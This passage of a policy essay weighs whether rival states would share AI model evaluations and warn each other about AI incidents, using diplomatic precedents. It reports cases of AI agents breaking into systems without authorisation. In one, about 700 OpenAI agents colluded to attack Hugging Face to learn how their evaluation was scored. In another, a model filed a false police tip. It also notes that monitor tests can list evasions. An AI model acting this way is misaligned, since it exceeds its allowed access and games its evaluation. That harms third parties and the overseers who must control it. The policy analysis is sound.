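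The main objection to sharing evaluations is that a test of how dangerous a model is often also measures how capable it is. If testers find that a model can break into well-defended computers, they have learned that it is dangerous and that its owner could use it to attack. However they word the result, they cannot report the danger without also revealing the ability to attack.

Governments care a great deal about this kind of strength. Bessent warned in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Some supporters of cooperation value it partly as a source of intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported former officials' view that safety talks gave Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument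 is sensible for an American audience, but it would give a Chinese official who read it good reason to say less at the next meeting.

A government that feared revealing its strength could also tell its testers not to try very hard. Its rival would struggle to distinguish a weak model from a half-hearted test, so the reports would no longer be useful, even if the laboratories went on sending them every month.

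A state has the most to hide just after a breakthrough, when its model is much more capable than its rival expects. That is also when the rival most needs to know about new dangers. An exchange of test results might therefore stop when it is most valuable, even without a political crisis. Sharing river data is less vulnerable to this problem, because a flood does not give the upstream country a new weapon to keep secret.

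This objection is convincing for states testing each other's most advanced models, but much weaker for neighbours testing a model made elsewhere, since the results show the foreign developer's strength rather than their own. The neighbours could still learn about each other's skill as testers, but revealing that matters less, and they could keep their most sensitive elicitation techniques for private tests.

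### Narrow scope

Cooperating states could leave out tests that measure military strength. Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap between American and Chinese documents on the need for transparency towards users, and they list reliability among the promising areas for cooperation. Laboratories could test whether a medical chatbot invents drug doses, or whether users can tell they are talking to a machine. Neither government would learn much from these tests about the other's ability to fight.

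But a narrow exchange leaves each state to deal with the more serious dangers alone. If India and Pakistan compared only medical errors, they would not reduce the risk of an AI agent attacking a power grid. A narrow start could lead to wider cooperation as the laboratories got to know each other, though the India–Pakistan agreement on nuclear sites has lasted for decades without expanding.

Bucknall and colleagues also suggest testing the systems that monitor and control AI models instead of the models themselves. They think this would not carry the same risk of improving a rival's abilities. That seems right, but the tests could produce a list of attacks that a monitoring system misses, which would help anyone trying to get past it. Laboratories would therefore do better to test a monitor that neither country uses for sensitive work.

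### A neutral host

A host in a third country could run the tests on its own computers, so neither rival would have to give the other access to its equipment. The host could publish combined findings, much as UNEP pooled pollution data in the Mediterranean. Bucknall and colleagues describe early demonstrations of secure test environments that keep the test data private. With further work, one state might be able to supply secret questions and another a model without either seeing the other's contribution.

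The rules might have to be as detailed as those of the Open Skies Treaty. Its members could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to photograph military sites, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own. States testing AI could similarly agree beforehand on the questions, the number of attempts and how much detail to report, and the model's owner could supply the computer.

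Such rules can make an intrusive exchange acceptable, but they do not guarantee that it will last. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia left the following year. A host can also lose its neutrality, as ICES did for Russia in 2022, or have to obey another country's export controls. Someone at the host institution might also see both the questions and the model, which would make the institution an obvious target for spies.

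### Pass or fail

The laboratories could also publish only whether a model had passed or failed. This would hide its exact score, but a rival who could choose a new pass mark for each test could halve the range of possible scores every time. Seven results would be enough to narrow a score between 0 and 100 to a range of less than one point (100 ÷ 2⁷ ≈ 0.8). The parties would therefore have to fix the pass mark in advance and limit repeat tests.

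Sampling error causes more trouble. Suppose the maximum failure rate allowed in the earlier example was 8%. A's laboratory, with 6%, would pass the model and B's, with 9%, would fail it. The verdicts would seem to contradict each other, although chance could explain the difference between the figures. If the true failure rate was 7.5%, two honest laboratories testing 500 prompts each would reach opposite verdicts about 42% of the time. They could avoid many of these disputes by adding a third verdict, "too close to call", and testing more prompts before deciding.

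When a safety test measures a dangerous ability, a fail means that the model has that ability. A government that reported that its model had failed a test for help with cyberattacks would therefore be telling its rival that the model was good at helping with them. Reporting only pass or fail would protect details such as which attacks worked, but the rival would still learn that some did. The government might prefer to publish nothing, but if it had published every earlier pass, the rival could infer almost as much from its silence.

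Rivals have sometimes let each other measure their military strength directly. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured the force of a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. The two governments had already agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons and needed a reliable way to check compliance. They were also on much better terms than a few years earlier. Neither India and Pakistan nor the United States and China have agreed a limit on how capable their AI models may be. The American–Chinese agreements on keeping humans in control of military decisions restrict how the two countries use AI, which a test of a model's abilities could not check. A joint test of either pair's most capable models would therefore reveal their strength without yet helping to verify an agreement.

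## Whether a state would warn a rival about an AI incident

A warning about an AI accident can reveal much less about a country's strength than a joint test of its best AI model. A government could tell a neighbour that an AI agent had entered the network of the neighbour's power company, that nobody had ordered this and that the agent was no longer running. It would not have to explain how the agent got in.

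Urgent warnings and later reports make such different demands that a government could sensibly agree to send one and refuse to send the other.

| | Urgent warning | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Limit the harm and keep the recipient from mistaking an accident for an attack | Help others prevent a similar failure |
| Speed | Minutes to hours | Weeks to months |
| Detail | What happened, where, and whom to call | Causes, failed safeguards and repairs |
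| Trust | The recipient has to believe it for long enough to hold back | The sender has to trust the recipient not to exploit the weakness |

AI has no equivalent of the international rules for investigating civil aviation accidents. Under those rules, the country investigating a serious crash should send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if possible. The investigation is meant only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame.

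India kept sending some flood warnings after it stopped sharing routine river data, which suggests that warnings are more likely than routine exchanges to continue through a crisis. But monsoons are natural, while an AI incident usually begins with somebody's system, so the government that sends the warning may have to admit a mistake.

### Why a government might stay silent or speak

Warning a rival about an AI incident can mean admitting a very embarrassing mistake. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts an incident that CNN first reported in September. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report. The report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. If Washington had told Beijing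 that spring, it would have had to admit that it had almost used force against a Chinese ship because of a software error.

Liability also gives companies a reason to stay silent. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face that summer, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A company that expects a lawsuit has reason to tell its own government as little as possible, and even more reason not to let that government share the information with a foreign one.

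A warning may also show an enemy which defences failed. If the enemy had not noticed the intrusion, the warning will be its first evidence of one, and it may not believe the explanation given.

The strongest reason for a state to warn a rival is to avoid retaliation for an accident. American and Chinese experts cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* say an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. One of them, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a scenario in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened.

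This reason is much weaker when the rival is unlikely to notice anything. A state will therefore tend to warn its rival about incidents the rival can already partly see, and leave less visible ones unreported.

Governments may also stay silent because they don't know about an incident. A company usually learns of it first, and the foreign ministry can't warn a rival until it is told. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, identify the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the American–Chinese plan.

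### The Indian missile of March 2022

India and Pakistan already have an agreement, made in 2007, to notify each other immediately of any accident relating to nuclear weapons that could spread radioactive fallout to both countries or start a nuclear war through misinterpretation. They can use the hotline between their foreign secretaries or the one between their directors-general of military operations, the senior officers who oversee each army's operations. Neither may pass the information to a third country without the other's consent, unless it concerns the environment, public health or safety. The agreement initially lasted five years, and the two governments extended it in 2012 and 2017.

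The duty to warn depends on how the accident could affect the other country, not on its technical cause. Negotiators of an AI agreement could take the same approach. India and Pakistan might never agree on what counts as an AI system, but each could agree to report any unauthorised software from its side that disrupted a hospital, a dam or a military network in the other country.

On 9 March 2022, India fired a BrahMos cruise missile by mistake. It flew for about seven minutes and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, roughly 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody.

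Pakistan's air force had tracked the missile from Indian territory. The next evening, Pakistan's military spokesman described the flight at a press conference and demanded an explanation. On 11 March, two days after the launch, India's defence ministry said a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused the accidental firing, and called the incident "deeply regrettable". Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately.

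No existing agreement clearly covered the accident. The 2007 agreement concerned nuclear weapons, and this missile was unarmed. A 2005 agreement requires each country to give notice of ballistic missile tests, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile and its launch was unplanned. A 1991 agreement requires each air force to investigate accidental airspace violations promptly and inform the other of the results, but the two governments wrote it with aircraft in mind.

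However, India could have called Pakistan in 2022 without an agreement, because the military hotline was available. The two countries used it in May 2025 to agree to stop fighting. India may have wanted to finish finding out what had happened first, or it may have hoped that Pakistan would keep quiet. A first message could have said only that the missile was India's, that it was unarmed and that nobody had ordered the launch.

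Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because its initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. If so, Pakistan held back because of its own evidence, not because India warned it. An AI incident might give the affected state less evidence. Radar showed a single missile on an odd course, but staff at a hospital whose computers have stopped working may not know for days whether the cause is an attack, an accident or a bad update.

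India shared even less with Pakistan when it later investigated the missile launch. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India held its own and in August 2022 dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. Pakistan rejected the findings as inadequate. India had good reasons not to let Pakistani officers study how it stores and fires its missiles, and a government would have similar reasons to keep a rival from examining a malfunctioning military AI system.

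### Disease and computer emergencies

Neighbours have done better at sharing information about disease. In 2003, during the second Palestinian uprising, health officials from Israel, Jordan and the Palestinian Authority founded the Middle East Consortium on Infectious Disease Surveillance. Two American non-profits, Search for Common Ground and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, supported it. The officials began with food poisoning, especially salmonella and shigella, and trained laboratory staff to use common methods so that they could compare results. They already had contacts across the borders when pandemic influenza broke out in 2009.

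The consortium's experience gives some support to starting with routine cases. An official who has discussed dozens of salmonella samples with a counterpart can better judge an alarming call about influenza. The health ministries also depend on each other for early news of outbreaks, because people and food carry infection across the borders.

This is better evidence that hostile neighbours would share news of faults in a chatbot they both use than that one would admit its own AI agent broke into the other's network. A salmonella outbreak is usually nobody's fault and reveals little about a country's armed forces. Most accounts of the consortium also come from people who worked in it or supported it, and the best-known ones predate the Gaza war that began in 2023.

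Computer emergencies are closer in subject to AI incidents. Many countries have a computer emergency response team, which helps organisations deal with attacks and warns others about them. Hundreds of public and private teams belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), founded in 1990. FIRST maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share a warning. A warning labelled "red" is only for the people who received it.

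In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. The suspended teams could still send emails, and individual engineers may have kept in touch, but they lost their place in the organisation where responders meet and learn whom to trust. As with ICES and the Barents Sea scientists, a technical network was no safer from politics than direct contact between governments. FIRST is legally based in the United States, and it had also suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls. An AI warning network based in one country would also be subject to that country's restrictions.

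### The American–Chinese channel

Four days before the September summit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed what became the American–Chinese incident channel, a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The United States kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. That was sensible, because the two governments could not have settled the dispute over chips in time.

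The published agreement is very short. In China's text, given in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has nearly the same sentence but uses "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The different names probably matter little by themselves. A more serious problem is that the fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

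Bessent added on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted by ChinaTechNews, and that the channel would let either government alert the other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he meant each government would quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models.

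This leaves out some likely cases. A criminal in a third country could download an open Chinese model and use it to attack an American bank. China might reasonably say that it had no incident to report, because the user was not Chinese.

#### What the governments have left undefined

Two days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as reportable or what either side should do after an alert. The meeting on 19 November does not seem to have settled these questions. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and Trump opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls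 also remained open.

Bessent presented the agreement to involve humans in military decisions as one of the trip's main achievements, but he did not mention the incident channel in the remarks AsiaOne reported. Even the agreement on military decisions did not appear in any written statement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). The governments may have settled more in private, but companies and local officials cannot follow a reporting rule they have not seen.

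Public health offers a model for the missing threshold. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a government considers four questions about an outbreak: is its impact serious, is it unusual or unexpected, could it spread internationally, and could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the organisation within 24 hours of making the assessment, even if officials do not yet know the cause.

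An AI version might use four questions: did the system reach computers outside its operator's control, could it still be active, could the other country mistake its actions for an attack, and could the same fault affect others? Two yes answers would again require an alert. Agreeing on the questions before the first incident, while neither government knows which of them will have to report one, matters more than exactly which questions they choose.

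It is also unclear who should handle a warning. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who discussed the proposal in New York, are economic officials, and neither the US Treasury nor He's staff would normally run the defence of a power grid. The two armed forces have separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. If an AI system disrupted a military network, the warning might need to go to the economic officials, the armed forces or both. Jiang has proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents.

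A duty to reply may be the hardest part to secure. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Such events normally cause anger, so a channel that works only when both sides want to talk will fail when it is most useful. The duty could require a state only to acknowledge the message within an hour, not to accept its contents.

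Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University quoted by Lim and Kok, argues that the system does not require the two countries to trust each other first, because it starts from weaknesses they share. This is true of setting up the channel, but using it takes a little more, because the state sending a warning has to expect that honesty will not make things worse.

### Warnings between India and Pakistan

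India and Pakistan have no public equivalent of the American–Chinese channel. At the United Nations in November 2026, Pakistan urged the Security Council to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). India, also speaking at the UN that month, called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict, as Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026) reported. These positions overlap, but they are principles for all states and don't specify whom a Pakistani officer should call in India.

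The two countries could start with the hotline between their directors-general of military operations. Officers already use it for routine calls, so they would quickly notice if it stopped working. A short protocol could add AI incidents to the subjects they discuss and use the 2007 agreement's wording about misinterpretation to decide when a warning is required. This would be much easier than founding a new institution, and neither government would have to receive a delegation. But soldiers may not be the right people to explain a fault in a hospital's software, and a warning from an enemy army could sound like a threat.

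Civilian teams could use a second route, the directory of national contacts for computer security incidents that the United Nations opened in 2024. Its organisers run tests to see whether the contacts respond. A failed test is embarrassing but harmless, and it shows which contacts need replacing before a crisis. The tests would have to be routine, because a government under pressure can stop answering. North Korea stopped taking South Korea's daily hotline calls in April 2023.

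For most hostile neighbours, the system at fault may also have been built in a third country. Suppose an Indian company uses an American agent to check its own network for weaknesses, and the agent strays into a Pakistani electricity company's network. Pakistani engineers see traffic from Indian addresses. The Indian company knows what it asked the agent to do, but the American developer may have the most complete record of what the agent did. India could truthfully tell Pakistan within an hour that it had not ordered an attack, but it might need the developer's help to explain why one seemed to be happening.

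### A minimal alert

The first message can be very short if both sides expect updates. Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, negotiated after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, a country reports the time, place and nature of an accident that could spread radiation across a border. It also gives the cause if it knows or can assume one, and adds details as they emerge. India and Pakistan both belong to the convention.

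An AI alert could have five fields: the time, the systems affected, whether the incident is contained, whether anyone intended it and whom to contact. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test, although both companies involved are American and no alert between rival governments was needed. The table shows what an alert could have contained soon after discovery and what investigators could add later.

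| Field | First alert | Later update |
|---|---|---|
| Time | July 2026, with the hour when someone first noticed the activity | The hour when the activity began |
| Systems affected | Hugging Face; full extent unknown | The systems and data that the agents reached |
| Contained? | Unknown until OpenAI has stopped the evaluation and both companies have checked their systems | Whether any agent remained active, and where |
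| Intended? | Not authorised by OpenAI; the agents' reasons unknown | The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored |
| Contact | A duty officer at OpenAI and one in the US government | The investigators |

The contact field needs no investigation. The time of discovery and the first affected system should be available about an hour after the incident is discovered. OpenAI could probably also have established quickly that none of its staff had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, since a small group would have been running the evaluation.

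The agents' reasons took much longer to establish. In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. A government that waited for this explanation would have sent its warning weeks late. But the sender can truthfully say "nobody authorised this" and "we do not know why the agents did it" on the first day, and both statements are useful.

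The "contained" field is the most likely to mislead. OpenAI would have had to account for all of the hundreds of agents involved, and only Hugging Face could thoroughly check its own computers. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the sender would have needed the recipient's help to complete the alert. Reporting a narrower fact, such as "we stopped the evaluation at 14:20", would therefore be safer than promising that the danger had passed.

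The alert is designed to leave out the method. A recipient might need some technical details to protect itself, such as which accounts to block, but the two countries' engineers could exchange those separately. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher quoted by EconoTimes, suggests that American–Chinese cooperation could begin with sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

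### When nobody notices for months

A fast channel is of little use if the developer does not know that anything has happened. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In July, one model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

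The harm was slight, because the tip was marked as spam. But the same delay could matter a great deal between enemies. If an Indian company's agent had sent a false report to a Pakistani police force during the fighting of May 2025, the two governments might have agreed a ceasefire and moved on to other disputes before anyone in India knew about the report.

The time limit in any agreement should therefore run from when a state discovers an incident, not from when it happens. This is fairer to the state sending the warning, but a dishonest government could easily claim that it discovered the incident late, and its rival could rarely prove otherwise. Requiring companies to keep records of what their AI agents do would help. So would telling foreign website owners how to report suspicious activity, since the victim may well notice first.

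AI incidents have already crossed borders. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia had little reason to suspect an American attack because it is a close ally of the United States, but Iran would probably have reacted very differently.

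### Whether the rival would believe it

A government that had attacked on purpose would also want to call the attack an accident. It could even spy using an AI agent that it claimed had gone astray, and warn its rival once it had the information it wanted. On this view, the rival should ignore such warnings, and a channel that carries them is useless or harmful.

The objection is strong for a bare statement about intentions, but even that can shift the odds. Suppose a recipient thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. It expects a government to send a message 80% of the time after an accident, and to send a false one 40% of the time after an attack. The probability of an accident, once the message arrives, is

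$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4}=\frac{2}{3}$$

These numbers are invented, and a one-in-three chance of an attack would still worry most generals. But suppose the message includes facts that the recipient can check and that an attacker would reveal only 5% of the time. If the facts prove true, the probability of an accident rises to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.025), or about 94%.

Some fields in the minimal alert allow such checks. The recipient can compare the reported time with its own records. If the sender says that it stopped its agents at 14:20, the recipient can see whether the suspicious traffic ended then. The strongest evidence is the name of an affected computer that the recipient had not discovered. Spies would rarely fake this, because doing so would give away access that nobody had noticed. Pakistan could make similar checks in 2022, because it had the missile's track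 and wreckage and could see that there was no warhead.

The recipient still cannot tell what anyone intended, or whether the sender copied secret files before raising the alarm. An attacker might reveal one point of access to protect three others. So although checkable facts can give the recipient more time, it should still search the rest of its network.

A channel also changes what the recipient can infer from silence. In the first example, the probability of an accident would fall from 50% to 25% if no message came, because honest governments usually send one after an accident. That gives an honest government a reason to speak quickly, but the inference is dangerous when the developer has not yet noticed its own accident. The recipient should therefore be able to ask questions through the channel as well as receive warnings. Asking "Is this yours?" would prompt the other government to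 start looking, and "we don't know yet, and we are checking" would be an honest answer.
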